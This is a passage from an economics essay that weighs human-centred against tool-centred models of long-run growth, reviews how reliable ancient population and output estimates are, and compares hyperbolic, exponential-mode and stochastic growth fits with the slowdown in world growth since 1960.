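A sharper test would compare groups that differ in one respect at a time. In the hypothetical example below, the toolkit is the set of tools a group inherits, and the last two columns show how many new tools it invents per century.

| Group | People | Kinds of tool inherited | New tools if people set the pace | New tools if the toolkit sets the pace |
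|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1,000 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2,000 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 2,000 | 40 | 2 | 2 |

Most historical comparisons are like the one between A and D, where both models predict the same result. The informative comparisons, between A and B or between B and C, are hard to find because in a Malthusian world group B would not stay the same size for long. Its better tools would feed more people, and within a few generations it would resemble group D.

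Some pairs of societies come close. In Kline and Boyd's data, the Trobriand Islands had about 8,000 people and 19 kinds of fishing tool, while Chuuk had about 9,200 people and 40 kinds. According to RDocumentation's description, the data set also records whether each society had high or low contact with other islands, and both of these had high contact. But it covers each society at only one time, so it can't show whether the people of Chuuk, who had more kinds of tool, were also inventing new ones faster.

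Archaeologists would need a dated sequence of tools from each island, along with population estimates that don't rely on the number of tools found. They would also have to separate local inventions from borrowed ones and choose islands with similar fish and materials. A laboratory could run the same test more quickly by giving equal-sized groups different starting kits and counting each group's improvements. The paper-plane experiment varied how many people each participant could learn from, but not the equipment.

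## How far the long-run data can be trusted

Kremer's tests depend on population figures for periods when hardly anyone counted people. Ancient China and Rome held censuses, but most estimates for dates before 1500 are educated guesses, and many of the newer guesses are lightly edited copies of older ones. Estimates of ancient output are even less reliable, because economists derive them from the population figures.

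### Where the population figures come from

*How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* (Newberry 2023) traces the sources of the best-known population series, Kremer's. Kremer used Edward Deevey's estimates (1960) for dates before 10,000 BC and United Nations figures from 1920 onwards. For the period in between, he relied mainly on the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones (1978). McEvedy and Jones based their own estimates for dates before 10,000 BC partly on the population density of present-day gorillas.

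Ben Garfinkel reviewed the same evidence in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and concluded that all of Kremer's estimates between 10,000 BC and 400 BC seem to go back to one speculative paragraph in an old book. The numbers also look more like the product of a rule than of evidence, because they almost exactly double every thousand years. A U.S. Census Bureau table of published estimates lists 7 million people in 4000 BC, 14 million in 3000 BC, 27 million in 2000 BC and 50 million in 1000 BC.

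McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. He and Jones were frank about their methods. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, quotes their admission that there were almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages, though they still printed figures for it. For Burma they cite a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, but their series begins in 400 BC. In their data, Afghanistan has exactly half of Iran's population in every year before 1900, and population doubles between AD 1 and 1000 in 35 percent of the countries with figures for both dates.

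The errors in McEvedy and Jones's population figures for single countries aren't random, so they can't be relied on to partly cancel in a world total, as random errors would. Where McEvedy and Jones had no evidence, they often estimated a place's population from the kind of economy they thought it had and the number of people that economy could feed. Any relationship between population and economic development found in their figures will therefore partly reflect their own assumptions.

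Other databases provide little independent confirmation. HYDE, a widely used historical database that Newberry considers the best available, is nearly identical to McEvedy and Jones for most early dates. McEvedy and Jones relied on work from the 1940s, and according to Guinnane they acknowledged that their world totals agree with earlier ones largely because of how they were constructed. Where researchers have worked independently, they often disagree. Early twentieth-century estimates of the population of North America before European contact ranged from 1.2 million to 18 million, and more recent ones still range from 1.2 million to 6.1 million. The Americas were also the worst fit in Kremer's regional comparison.

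The general direction of population change is safer to rely on. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) calls estimates for the deep past deeply fraught, but reports general agreement that world population has risen more or less continuously since farming began. Even so, the demographer Jean-Noël Biraben's series, one of those in the Census Bureau's table, falls from 255 million in AD 1 to 206 million in 400. Knowing that population rose also doesn't show whether it grew steadily, in jumps or at an ever faster rate. Researchers need growth rates to distinguish these patterns, and growth rates are much more sensitive to errors than the direction of change.

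### From people to output

Most curves fitted to ancient output use a series by the economist Brad DeLong. He started with Kremer's population figures and Angus Maddison's estimates of income per person for the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. From roughly 1850 to 1950, while average incomes were still low, world population grew faster when income per person was higher. DeLong assumed the same relation held earlier, used it to infer ancient incomes from ancient population growth, and multiplied income by population to get output.

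A mistake in one population figure therefore affects the output series twice. If the estimate for AD 1 is too low, population appears to grow faster afterwards than it really did. The formula then also assigns too high an income to people in those later centuries, so output appears to accelerate even more than population.

Maddison's series starts in AD 1. For the first 1,500 years he used McEvedy and Jones extensively, though he replaced 23 percent of their country population figures for the year 1000 and 40 percent of those for 1500. Some of his changes were large. For example, he doubled their figure for Peru in 1000. One version of DeLong's series follows Maddison's approach to income and assumes that people before 1500 lived at a constant level near subsistence, so its output figures for that period are just population multiplied by a constant.

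These series can't show whether ancient people became better equipped, because nobody measured their equipment or even their income. Switching from Kremer's population data to DeLong's output data changes the unit but adds almost no new evidence about the period before 1800.

### One disputed number

Much can depend on a single guess, such as the population in AD 1. Suppose the world had 4 million people in 10,000 BC, as McEvedy and Jones estimated, and 450 million in 1500, a round figure within the published range of 425 to 540 million. Estimates for AD 1 in the U.S. Census Bureau table run from 170 million to 400 million.

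| Population in AD 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Growth per year, AD 1 to 1500 | What happens to growth after AD 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 million (McEvedy and Jones) | 0.037% | 0.065% | Speeds up by 73% |
| 243 million (break-even) | 0.041% | 0.041% | Stays the same |
| 300 million (United Nations, 1999) | 0.043% | 0.027% | Slows by 37% |
| 400 million (highest estimate) | 0.046% | 0.008% | Slows by 83% |

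Growth speeds up after AD 1 if the population that year was below 243 million and slows down if it was above. The starting population is also uncertain, with published estimates between 1 million and 10 million, but it matters less. Across that range, the threshold only moves from about 203 million to 274 million, so an AD 1 population of 170 million always gives a speedup and one of 300 million always gives a slowdown.

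McEvedy and Jones's figure of 170 million is the lowest on the list. According to Guinnane, they defended it partly because it fitted the "exponentially rising curve" that they thought best described the growth of humanity. With that figure, growth is fairly steady until the year 1000, and most of the speedup comes in the following five centuries. But because they defended the figure partly by its fit to a curve, it can't serve as evidence for the curve's shape.

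The change would barely affect Kremer's overall regression, which gets most of its fit from the high growth rates of recent centuries. But everyone agrees that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution. Kremer's distinctive prediction is that growth had already been speeding up for thousands of years before that, and the evidence for this is much weaker. Using the population data up to 1700, Garfinkel estimated the exponent that relates the growth rate to population size. An exponent of 0 means steady exponential growth, and 1 means Kremer's hyperbola. The confidence interval ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which excludes Kremer's value but allows for steady growth, moderate acceleration or a slight slowdown.

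### Counting what people left behind

Archaeologists can estimate past populations without relying on McEvedy and Jones. One method is to collect radiocarbon dates from a region's bones, charcoal and other remains, and assume that centuries with more dated objects had more people. Garfinkel considers such counts better grounded than the world totals, and finds that they conflict at least weakly with hyperbolic growth. In several regions, the counts show a burst of population growth that the archaeologists link to the start of intensive farming.

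The method has two main problems. First, remains decay. If half of all surviving objects disappeared every 5,000 years, a population that never changed would appear to double every 5,000 years. Researchers can correct for this only if they know the rate of loss, which varies with soil and climate. Second, the number of objects per person changes. A village of potters may leave far more behind than an equally large band of hunters, so a richer toolkit can look like a larger population. The AI researcher Paul Christiano distrusts the counts most for periods when people changed how they lived and what they made, which are the periods of greatest interest here.

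Christiano also objected that the dividing lines fall at different points in different regions, and that a two-piece curve would seem to fit well even if growth had been continuous and noisy. Garfinkel conceded that archaeologists may sometimes date the start of "intensive" farming by the population growth it is supposed to explain. He gave about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are almost useless for this question.

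Genetic data give an effective population size, a measure of how much genetic diversity a population passes on, which can fall while the number of people rises. In an example from one commenter on Garfinkel's review, a tribe with better farming wipes out a distant tribe and settles its land. Soon there are more people than before but much less genetic diversity. Garfinkel accepted that such data probably can't show how fast the total population grew.

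### Three curves through the same history

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to about 2,000 years of population estimates. In their formula, population is almost inversely proportional to the time left before 13 November 2026, when it becomes infinite. The formula matched past data remarkably well. Scott Alexander retells the story in *1960* (2019).

The world had about 3 billion people in 1960, 67 years before the date when the curve becomes infinite. A curve of this kind doubles each time the remaining time halves, so it gives 6 billion for 1993, when the actual population was about 5.6 billion, and 12 billion for 2010, when it was about 7 billion. For early October 2026, five weeks before the date, it gives about 2 trillion, compared with an actual figure of a little over 8 billion. The curve stayed close to the actual population for three decades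 after publication and then failed completely, and no one could have told from the formula when that would happen.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) proposed that growth is usually exponential but occasionally switches to a much faster rate. He used DeLong's output series but replaced the oldest population figures with estimates from genetics. His preferred version of the model has three exponential growth modes.

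| Mode | Doubling time | Largest part of the economy from |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

This model had an average error of 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The better fit is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because a curve that comes within 2 percent of these data is mostly fitting guesses. The United Nations figure for AD 1, for example, is 76 percent higher than the one in DeLong's data.

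Hanson's model also overestimates recent growth. In the model, the industrial mode makes up half the economy in 2020, so growth should have been about halfway between the farming and industrial rates. That is 5 to 6 percent a year and still rising, whereas the world economy grew by about 3 percent a year in the 2010s.

If a fourth mode sped growth up as much as earlier modes did, the economy would double about every one to two weeks. That forecast is based on only three earlier jumps, one of them the step from the evolution of animal brains to hunting.

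David Roodman, who wrote the statistical analysis of world output that Open Philanthropy published, kept the idea of continuous acceleration but made it random. In its simplest form, his equation is

growth rate of output = s · Y^B

where Y is the size of the economy, s is a constant and B determines how strongly growth responds to size. Random shocks are added at every moment, and their effects build up, since an economy that has a lucky century is larger and therefore tends to grow faster in the next. Roodman's estimate of B is about 0.55. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which also uses DeLong's data, implies a value between 0.5 and 0.75.

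Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, as in Kremer's model. Roodman replied that the important question is whether B is above 0, because any positive value makes growth accelerate and, if nothing intervenes, reach infinity at a finite date. Garfinkel agreed. The table starts with growth of 3 percent a year and leaves out the shocks.

| B | Growth rate once the economy has doubled | Years until output would be infinite |
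|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | never |
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 333 |
| 0.55 | 4.4% | 61 |
| 1 | 6.0% | 33 |

So Roodman is right that rejecting B = 1 doesn't rule out acceleration. But the size of B matters a lot for forecasts. If B were 0.1, growth would take centuries to become explosive, and during the first doubling the acceleration would be too small to notice in the statistics.

Because the shocks accumulate, the model allows very different histories. Garfinkel recalls that when Roodman reran it from 10,000 BC, growth took off before AD 1 in about a quarter of the runs. This makes the model hard to refute. When fitted to the data up to 1700, it gave only about a 10 percent chance of output as high as in 1820, so the Industrial Revolution was a mild surprise under the model.

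Growth since then has been slower than the model's central path. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists how long each doubling of world output took in DeLong's series. The doubling that ended in 1960 took 20 years, the next took 15, the one after that 20, and the latest took longer than that. With B at 0.55 and no shocks, each doubling should take about two thirds as long as the last. The doublings after 1960 would then have taken roughly 14, 9 and 6 years, and output would have become infinite around 2003. Christiano, who defends the continuous model, acknowledges that the modern slowdown is in the tail of the model's predictions.

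### One transition or continuous acceleration

Garfinkel thinks a single change around the Industrial Revolution explains the record at least as well as continuous acceleration. On this view, growth before about 1500 was slow and irregular, with no clear upward trend. Then a barrier fell or a new feedback loop began, and growth rose to a much higher rate within a few centuries.

Christiano agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but argued that removing them takes away one of the main pieces of evidence against continuous acceleration as well as one piece for it. The remaining data show a very slow start and clear acceleration after 1500. A series of three exponentials needs a separate growth rate for each period and dates for the switches, while the hyperbolic model needs only a few numbers for all of history. Extra numbers make it easier to fit any data, so Christiano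 considered the simpler model more likely before comparing how well the two fit. He added that the three exponentials fit the data after 1500 very poorly, because the growth rate kept rising for centuries instead of jumping once.

One of his calculations shows how much still depends on the estimate for AD 1. If the economy grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, and had always grown at that rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold in the 10,000 years before AD 1. With 170 million people in AD 1 and unchanged incomes, the world population in 10,000 BC would have been only about 13,000. This is far too low, so growth must have sped up at some point. But if the economy only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same reasoning implies roughly 100-fold growth before AD 1, which is quite plausible, so steady growth over the whole period is hard to rule out.

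Garfinkel doubted that the period after 1500 could decide the matter. A transition that spread from one country to another over several centuries would produce a gradual rise in world growth, whatever happened inside each country. Potatoes and maize also reached the Old World from the Americas during these centuries, a one-off event that may have caused much of the population growth. The data for this period are still poor. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 percent.

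Garfinkel gave several reasons, independent of world totals, for favouring a transition. The Industrial Revolution began in Britain, while China, with about 30 times as many people, is usually thought to have made little technological progress in the same period. South Korea has at times grown roughly ten times as fast as North Korea, so a barrier other than small population can hold growth back for decades. Most of the economic historians he has read also describe a break. He also listed seven differences between farming and industrial economies, including their energy sources, education and political institutions. Christiano answered that growth should have sped up gradually unless something explains why all seven changed at the same time. Garfinkel thought they had changed within a few centuries and could have triggered one another, though he admitted that the causal explanations are never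 entirely satisfying.

Christiano has the better argument on simplicity, but simplicity is a weak guide when the data are this poor and how growth works may have changed. A farming economy that adds fields and oxen could follow a quite different growth equation from an industrial economy with research laboratories. Garfinkel's argument about Britain is also weaker than it looks against a model with large random shocks, in which some region has to be first and the timing is mostly luck.

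Christiano and Garfinkel differ less in their forecasts than in their accounts of history. Christiano sums up what the past implies about a new acceleration as "maybe, maybe not". Garfinkel thinks that two past jumps in growth would make a third more likely than not, if that record were the only evidence.

### Why a settled curve would not be enough

Even if perfect population records proved Christiano right, we couldn't tell from the growth curve alone whether people or tools drove growth. The two grew together for most of history, so a feedback loop driven by either would produce the same curve.

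Proving Garfinkel right wouldn't settle the question either, because the transition has both human-centred and tool-centred explanations. The economic historian Joel Mokyr emphasises the growth of useful knowledge, which depends on people who investigate, write and teach. In Robert Allen's account, as Garfinkel summarises it, expanding trade made English wages unusually high and England already had very cheap coal, so it paid to invent machines that saved labour and burned fuel. Other places had also had high wages at some point, but not such cheap energy. If Allen is right, energy was a bottleneck that English inventors happened to escape.

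Garfinkel's reading of agricultural history suggests that tools also contributed more to growth before industrialisation than Kremer's model implies. He lists the clearing of land, the spread of better crops and the growing number of farmers with draught animals as probable sources of growth. A farmer who gets an ox becomes more productive even if nobody has invented anything new. Tools therefore drove some growth, but this doesn't show what limited the supply of new inventions.

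In the same exchange, the economic historian Anton Howes pointed out another limitation of world totals. An invention's effect on total output depends on the size of the industry that uses it. Even a huge improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have changed the total, because most people farmed. Invention could therefore have been accelerating for centuries before growth sped up.

### Records that separate people from tools

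Patents and scientific publications come closer to measuring invention. According to Hanson, the number of scientific journals doubled about every 30 years between 1650 and 1750, and about every 15 years after that. World output in 1750 took about a century to double, so science was growing several times as fast as the economy. He also reports that the number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years, while the number of American engineers doubled every 10. If the number of engineers elsewhere grew as quickly, each doubling of discoveries required two doublings of engineers. Equipment may have grown faster still, so these figures alone can't show which input was scarce.

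Patent records give names, places and dates, so a researcher could compare towns with similar numbers of craftsmen, only some of which had acquired steam engines or precision lathes. A simple count of patents would be misleading because laws and fees also affect how many inventors apply, but comparing towns under the same law would remove much of that problem.

Counts of instruments would fill the largest gap in the data. Historians could record when each observatory got a better telescope or each workshop a more accurate measuring device, and how many people worked there before and after. If discoveries rose soon after new equipment arrived and the number of staff stayed the same, that would support a tool-centred model. The main problem is that the best researchers tend to get the best instruments, so the most useful cases would be those where equipment arrived for reasons unrelated to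 the researchers' ability, such as a bequest.

Energy use is a rough measure of how much work people's tools do. Before fossil fuels, most of that energy came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. Wind and water helped, but their power had to be used where it was captured. Garfinkel considers these limits a soft ceiling on growth. But in most countries total energy use rises closely with output, so we should expect the two to be correlated under either model. A more informative test would be whether regions on top of easily mined coal became more inventive than otherwise similar regions that had to pay to transport it.

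Scarce inputs earn high returns, so historians could compare the wages of engineers and instrument makers with the prices of fuel and equipment to help judge whether human skill was the bottleneck. Regional figures are better than national ones for this comparison, because skilled workers could be scarce in one town and plentiful in another.

Such records cover centuries rather than millennia, but they can be far more accurate than the world totals. For England and Wales, the historians E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield worked backwards from the 1841 census, using estimates of births, deaths and migration, to get annual populations from 1541 onwards. Guinnane points out that their results differ substantially from those of McEvedy and Jones. For the second half of the seventeenth century, McEvedy and Jones estimate that the population grew by 0.26 percent a year, while Wrigley and Schofield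 estimate that it shrank by 0.07 percent a year. The supply of potential inventors was therefore growing by one estimate and slightly shrinking by the other.

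## The slowdown since 1960 and its rival explanations

Growth estimates since 1960 rest on national accounts rather than guesses about ancient populations. World output grew by more than 5 percent a year in the 1960s and by about 3 percent a year in the 2010s. In January the World Bank (2026) warned that the 2020s were on track to be the weakest decade since the 1960s. By June the World Bank (2026) put growth at 2.9 percent in 2025 and forecast 2.5 percent for 2026 and 2.8 percent for 2027.

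Vinding describes a steady decline since 1960. The table shows a different pattern. It combines two World Bank series from FRED, *Constant GDP per capita for the World* and *Population Growth for World*.

| Period | Growth of world output per year | Growth of population | Growth of output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–1970 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 1971–1980 | 3.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1981–1990 | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
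| 1991–2000 | 3.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2001–2010 | 3.0% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 2011–2019 | 3.0% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 2020–2024 | 2.5% | 0.9% | 1.6% |

Between the 1960s and the 2010s, economic growth fell by about 2 percentage points. Population growth fell by 0.8 points and economic growth per person by 1.2, so the demographic transition directly explains about 40 percent of the slowdown.

But nearly all of the slowdown had happened by the 1980s, and slower population growth explains only about a tenth of that early drop. From the 1980s until the pandemic, total growth stayed close to 3 percent, because growth per person recovered about as fast as population growth fell. Any explanation of the slowdown therefore has to account for a sharp fall in growth per person in the 1970s, followed by a partial recovery.

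Some of that fall probably has little to do with invention. Western Europe and Japan grew quickly after the war partly by adopting technology that already existed, and such growth slows as countries catch up. The table also probably understates recent growth somewhat, because the World Bank converts national output at market exchange rates, which gives China and India less weight than their production justifies.

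### Counting in doublings

The slowdown since 1960 covers only about sixty years of a 12,000-year history, but world output doubled three times in that period, in about 15, 23 and 24 years. Vinding counts doublings instead of years because, in models of accelerating growth, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy and not on the date. In DeLong's estimates, the three doublings that ended in 1715 took about 2,300 years, starting around 600 BC.

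Vinding argues that the economy was growing faster after every earlier set of three doublings than before it, so the recent fall in growth rates has no precedent. He treats this as weak evidence that the long era of rising growth rates is over. Roodman's model fits recent growth poorly, and the misfit also looks worse when measured as three doublings than as six decades.

Doublings are the right unit for testing a model in which size determines growth, but the claim about precedent is less certain. Vinding thinks errors in the ancient data hardly matter, because three doublings used to take so long that people must have become better at producing growth along the way. But the published estimates allow for an exception. They imply that population grew by about 0.06 percent a year between 2000 and 1000 BC. If the United Nations figure for AD 1 is right, population grew by only about 0.03 percent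 a year over the 1,500 years after that date, when there were roughly ten times as many people as in the earlier period. That would be a slowdown across slightly more than three doublings, though nobody knows whether it happened.

Doublings of output are also the wrong unit for testing the number-of-minds version of the human-centred model. World population has risen about 2.7-fold since 1960, less than one and a half doublings, so supporters of that version can say that the extra output did not turn into extra inventors. The argument from doublings counts much more strongly against a loop driven purely by tools. If the stock of tools kept pace with output, it is now about eight times as large as in 1960, and technology should be improving about eight times as fast.

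### Fewer new minds

If the number of minds limits growth, slower growth in the number of researchers should eventually slow the economy. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) finds some evidence that growth in the number of researchers has slowed. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the number grew by 4.1 percent a year between 1981 and 2003 but by 2.8 percent a year between 2003 and 2018. Adding China and Russia removes most of this slowdown, although some Chinese research may help the country catch up with existing technology instead of extending it.

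However, slower population growth came too late to explain the main fall in economic growth per person. World population growth peaked in the 1960s and early 1970s, and a child needs two or three decades to become a researcher. Fewer births could have affected invention from the 1990s onwards, but growth per person had already fallen by the early 1980s.

A shortage of minds may still matter for future growth. Jones shows that if the number of researchers shrinks steadily, technology approaches a ceiling. Suppose technology now improves by 1 percent a year, the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year, λ is 1 and φ is −2. Technology then levels off about 59 percent above its present level.

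The world has many potential researchers, but employing more of them would raise growth only modestly. Jones counts fewer than 10 million full-time researchers among more than 7 billion people, and women made up less than 12 percent of American inventors in 2016. Using his preferred estimate, he calculates that seven times as many researchers would eventually raise incomes by about 91 percent. If half of that gain came within a century, it would add at most about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth.

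### Ideas that are harder to find

Growth can also slow because each researcher achieves less. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures research productivity by dividing growth in total factor productivity (TFP) by research effort. It finds that US research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. TFP growth fell by less than a factor of two, so most of the decline in research productivity comes from an increase in research effort that did not speed up growth.

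They find similar declines in individual fields. For chips, they report the 18-fold fall in research productivity that Thorstad cites, though the estimate ranges from 8-fold to 352-fold depending on which firms and research budgets they include. Research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. Results varied widely among individual firms, but research productivity fell in more than 85 percent of the sample.

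These figures measure how much effort it takes to raise technology by a given *percentage*. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark, and Bloom and his co-authors concede that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The objection matters a lot for chips, because transistor counts rose far faster than research effort. Jones puts φ at about 0.8 for chips, which means earlier progress made further absolute improvements easier.

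Jones estimates that φ is about −2 for the whole US economy if λ is 1. At that value, even absolute improvements are getting harder, so the choice of benchmark doesn't explain the decline. For corn and soybeans, φ is even lower, around −5 or −6.

One possible reason ideas get harder to find is that people have to learn more before they can contribute anything new. Bloom and his co-authors cite work by the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors were getting their first patents at later ages and working in larger teams. If people do have to learn more, human learning is part of the problem, and a machine that could absorb an entire field might help. It would help less if ideas are harder to find because researchers have already made the best discoveries.

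### People and equipment in one number

We can't tell from the 41-fold decline whether people or tools are the bottleneck, because Bloom and his co-authors measure research effort in money. They divide research spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, and call the result the "effective number of researchers". If those earnings are $100,000, a laboratory that spends $1 million counts as ten researchers, whether it spends the money on ten researchers or spends $200,000 on two researchers and $800,000 on microscopes.

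The method suits their question, which is whether a constant population could sustain exponential growth. But it hides the ratio of people to equipment, which the two models disagree about. For example, a hypothetical field might start with equal spending on researchers and equipment, then raise its total spending 18-fold while wages and equipment prices stay the same. The table applies the earlier equation for research effort to this field, with σ set to 0.5.

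| How the field expands | Measured effort | Effort if a = 0.9 (human-centred) | Effort if a = 0.1 (tool-centred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 times the researchers, 18 times the equipment | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 times the researchers, 33 times the equipment | 18 | 3.3 | 16.5 |

If the field's growth rate stayed constant, as it did for chips, the human-centred model implies that ideas in the second row became only 3.3 times as hard to find, and that the rest of the measured decline came from buying equipment for too few researchers. Under the tool-centred model, ideas became 16.5 times as hard to find. To choose between the models, we would need separate counts of researchers and equipment in each field.

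### Inventions that can happen only once

The economist Robert Gordon, in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), argues that many of the great innovations of 1870 to 1970 were one-off improvements. For example, a house can get running water for the first time only once, and later improvements to the plumbing can't repeat that gain. According to Bloom and colleagues, Gordon regards the faster US productivity growth of 1996 to 2004 as a temporary blip and expects a return, at best, to the slower pace of 1973 to 1996. Tyler Cowen made a related case in *The Great Stagnation* (2011), writing in the subtitle that America "ate all the low-hanging fruit of modern history".

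Vinding combines this argument with his point about physical limits, which he extends from motors, power lines and signals to computing. Transistors can't be smaller than an atom, and quantum effects will probably stop them from shrinking before they reach that size. He also points out that the fastest supercomputers had only about a tenth of the performance implied by the trend from 1993 to 2013. Processor speeds, the cost of hard-drive storage and the energy efficiency of computing have all improved more slowly than before.

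The one-off inventions fit the timing of the slowdown better than the physical limits do. The supercomputer trend weakened only after about 2010, some three decades after world growth dropped to 3 percent, and growth stayed at 3 percent through the rest of the 2010s. Radio signals already travelled at the speed of light in 1900, yet growth sped up for decades afterwards as people found more uses for radio.

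Energy is the most plausible tool-related cause of the 1970s slowdown. World growth fell from 6.4 percent in 1973 to 0.6 percent in 1975, after oil prices roughly quadrupled. But growth per person never returned to the 3 percent of the 1960s, even after oil became cheap again in 1986. An energy shortage may have started the slowdown, but by itself it can't explain why growth stayed lower.

Limits on existing technologies also matter less if new technologies keep replacing them, as the commenter on Vinding's essay argued. Steam power gave way to electricity and combustion engines, and new fields such as gene editing have since appeared. Bloom and his co-authors tested an extreme form of this reply, in which existing products never improve and all growth comes from inventing new ones. In that case, a constant total number of researchers should produce steady growth. But total research effort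 rose 23-fold and growth did not speed up, so inventing the new technologies that kept growth going has taken ever more effort.

That result is about the past and doesn't show that a particular new technology, such as fusion, would bring only ordinary gains. Vinding cites an estimate that information processing would reach its theoretical limits within 250 years at current growth rates. Such a limit would be a good reason to expect growth to slow eventually, but it can't explain a slowdown that began in the 1970s.

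### Where American growth came from

US income per person has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, which may seem odd if ideas have become much harder to find. Jones explains this by dividing the growth since the 1950s into its sources.

| Source of growth in US income per person | Percentage points per year |
|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
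| A larger share of people in research | 0.7 |
| Better use of talent and other resources | 0.3 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| More capital relative to output | 0 |
| Total | 2.0 |

All of these sources except population growth eventually run out. Schooling rose by almost a year per decade in the twentieth century, but people can't spend their whole lives in school. Opening professions to women and Black Americans raised productivity, but those gains stop once discrimination is gone. Jones calculates that population growth of 1 percent a year would, by itself, raise incomes by about 0.3 percent a year. On this account, growth would have slowed much more without one-off improvements.

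Some of the entries are rough. Jones says he "pencils in" the 0.3 points for better use of resources. He also assumes, without estimating it here, that doubling research effort eventually raises income by about 26 percent. That assumption determines how he divides the contribution of ideas between population growth and the rising share of researchers.

Every source that contributes to growth in Jones's accounting concerns people, but the result can't test the human-centred model because Jones starts by assuming that only people produce ideas. The zero for capital is also misleading. Capital grew about as fast as output, and Jones attributes that growth to the education and ideas that made the investment worthwhile. In the more conventional accounting used earlier for TFP, where capital earns a third of income, a 2 percent annual rise in equipment per person would account for about 0.7 of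 the 2 percentage points of growth.

### Are people less inventive than they were?

Vinding also argues that a decline in innovations per person helps explain why growth slowed. He relies partly on a graph showing a fivefold drop. The commenter objected that the graph came from an analysis of Isaac Asimov's 1993 history of science. Asimov may have missed recent discoveries, or nobody may yet have recognised their importance. Science had also split into many more fields, whose achievements were harder for an outsider to judge. The decline in the graph also began around 1900, long before growth slowed.

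Vinding replied that a decline which began in 1900 could still have contributed to slower growth after 1960. He added that people had increasingly used computers since about 1950, so output per unit of human and machine thinking must have fallen even faster. These points may be right, but they don't make the list more reliable. World population more than tripled between 1900 and 1993, so if a historian gave every decade the same number of pages, the discoveries listed per person would fall by more than two thirds, even if people had remained just as inventive.

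The World Bank figures provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of discoveries. In the 1960s, when the world had about 3.4 billion people, output per person grew by 3.1 percent a year, or about 0.9 points per billion people. In the 2010s, with about 7.5 billion people, it grew by 1.8 percent a year, or about 0.25 points per billion. Growth per billion people therefore fell by more than two thirds. This measure reflects catch-up growth and education as well as invention, but it supports Vinding's general claim much better than the list does.

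### Which versions of the models survive

The decline per billion people counts heavily against the simplest form of Kremer's model, and the argument from doublings counts even more heavily against a purely tool-driven loop. Both models can still fit the slowdown if φ is low enough (below 1 for the number-of-minds version, below zero for the tool-driven loop), and Jones's estimate of −2 for the US economy meets both conditions. Because falling research productivity helps both models fit the slowdown, it doesn't show which is right.

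A φ of −2 would weaken forecasts of explosive growth, though. In Kremer's loop, with α at two thirds and λ at 1, growth stops accelerating at exactly that value. Machine workers could restore the loop and perhaps bring fast growth, but the growth rate would not keep rising. It would keep rising if φ were 0.8, the value for chips. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether machine researchers would face conditions like those in the whole economy or those in the chip industry, and the estimate for the whole economy relies on a measure of research effort that mixes people with equipment.

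Vinding's version of the tool-centred model better fits the differences between fields. If each technology has its own limits, ideas should get harder to find at different rates in chips, crops and medicine, as they did. He also expects a gradual, continuing decline in growth, which fits the world data less well because growth barely changed between the 1980s and the 2010s. The weaker growth of the 2020s could be the start of another decline, but those years include a pandemic.

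The slowdown is hardly evidence against Good's argument about far better minds, because nobody has built such minds and set them to work on research. It does count against the idea that better-educated minds permanently raise the growth rate. Americans born in the 1970s spent almost 14 years in education, about twice as long as those born in the 1880s, yet growth did not accelerate. Jones argues that an extra year of school raises a worker's productivity only once, so schooling keeps adding to growth only if each generation gets more of it than the last.

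## What past automation shows about machines and people

Computers have beaten people at arithmetic since the 1950s, and they now store far more than anyone could remember. Jones estimates that a desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s. Yet US income per person has kept growing at roughly 2 percent a year, as it did before computers existed. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, calls the computer boom the only burst of US productivity growth since the 1970s slowdown. Output per hour rose by roughly 3 percent a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and then the burst faded.

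Vinding counts this against the human-centred model. Its supporters can reply that the tasks left to people limited output. In Jones's example, a computer inverts a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

Both readings predict that free arithmetic adds little by itself, because other things that production needs remain scarce. They differ on whether those things are mostly tools or mostly people. It's also possible that growth would have slowed without computers. Jones describes this as a pessimistic but possible view of electricity, engines and semiconductors. The growth rate can't show which explanation is right, so it helps to know which inputs improved and how fast.

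### Tasks, machines and people

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure this for US private business from 1950 to 2023, and for five industries over somewhat shorter periods. They extend the task model of Aghion, Jones and Jones. Production needs a fixed list of tasks with a σ below 1 between them, but within a single task machines and people are perfect substitutes:

output of a task = m · machines + p · people

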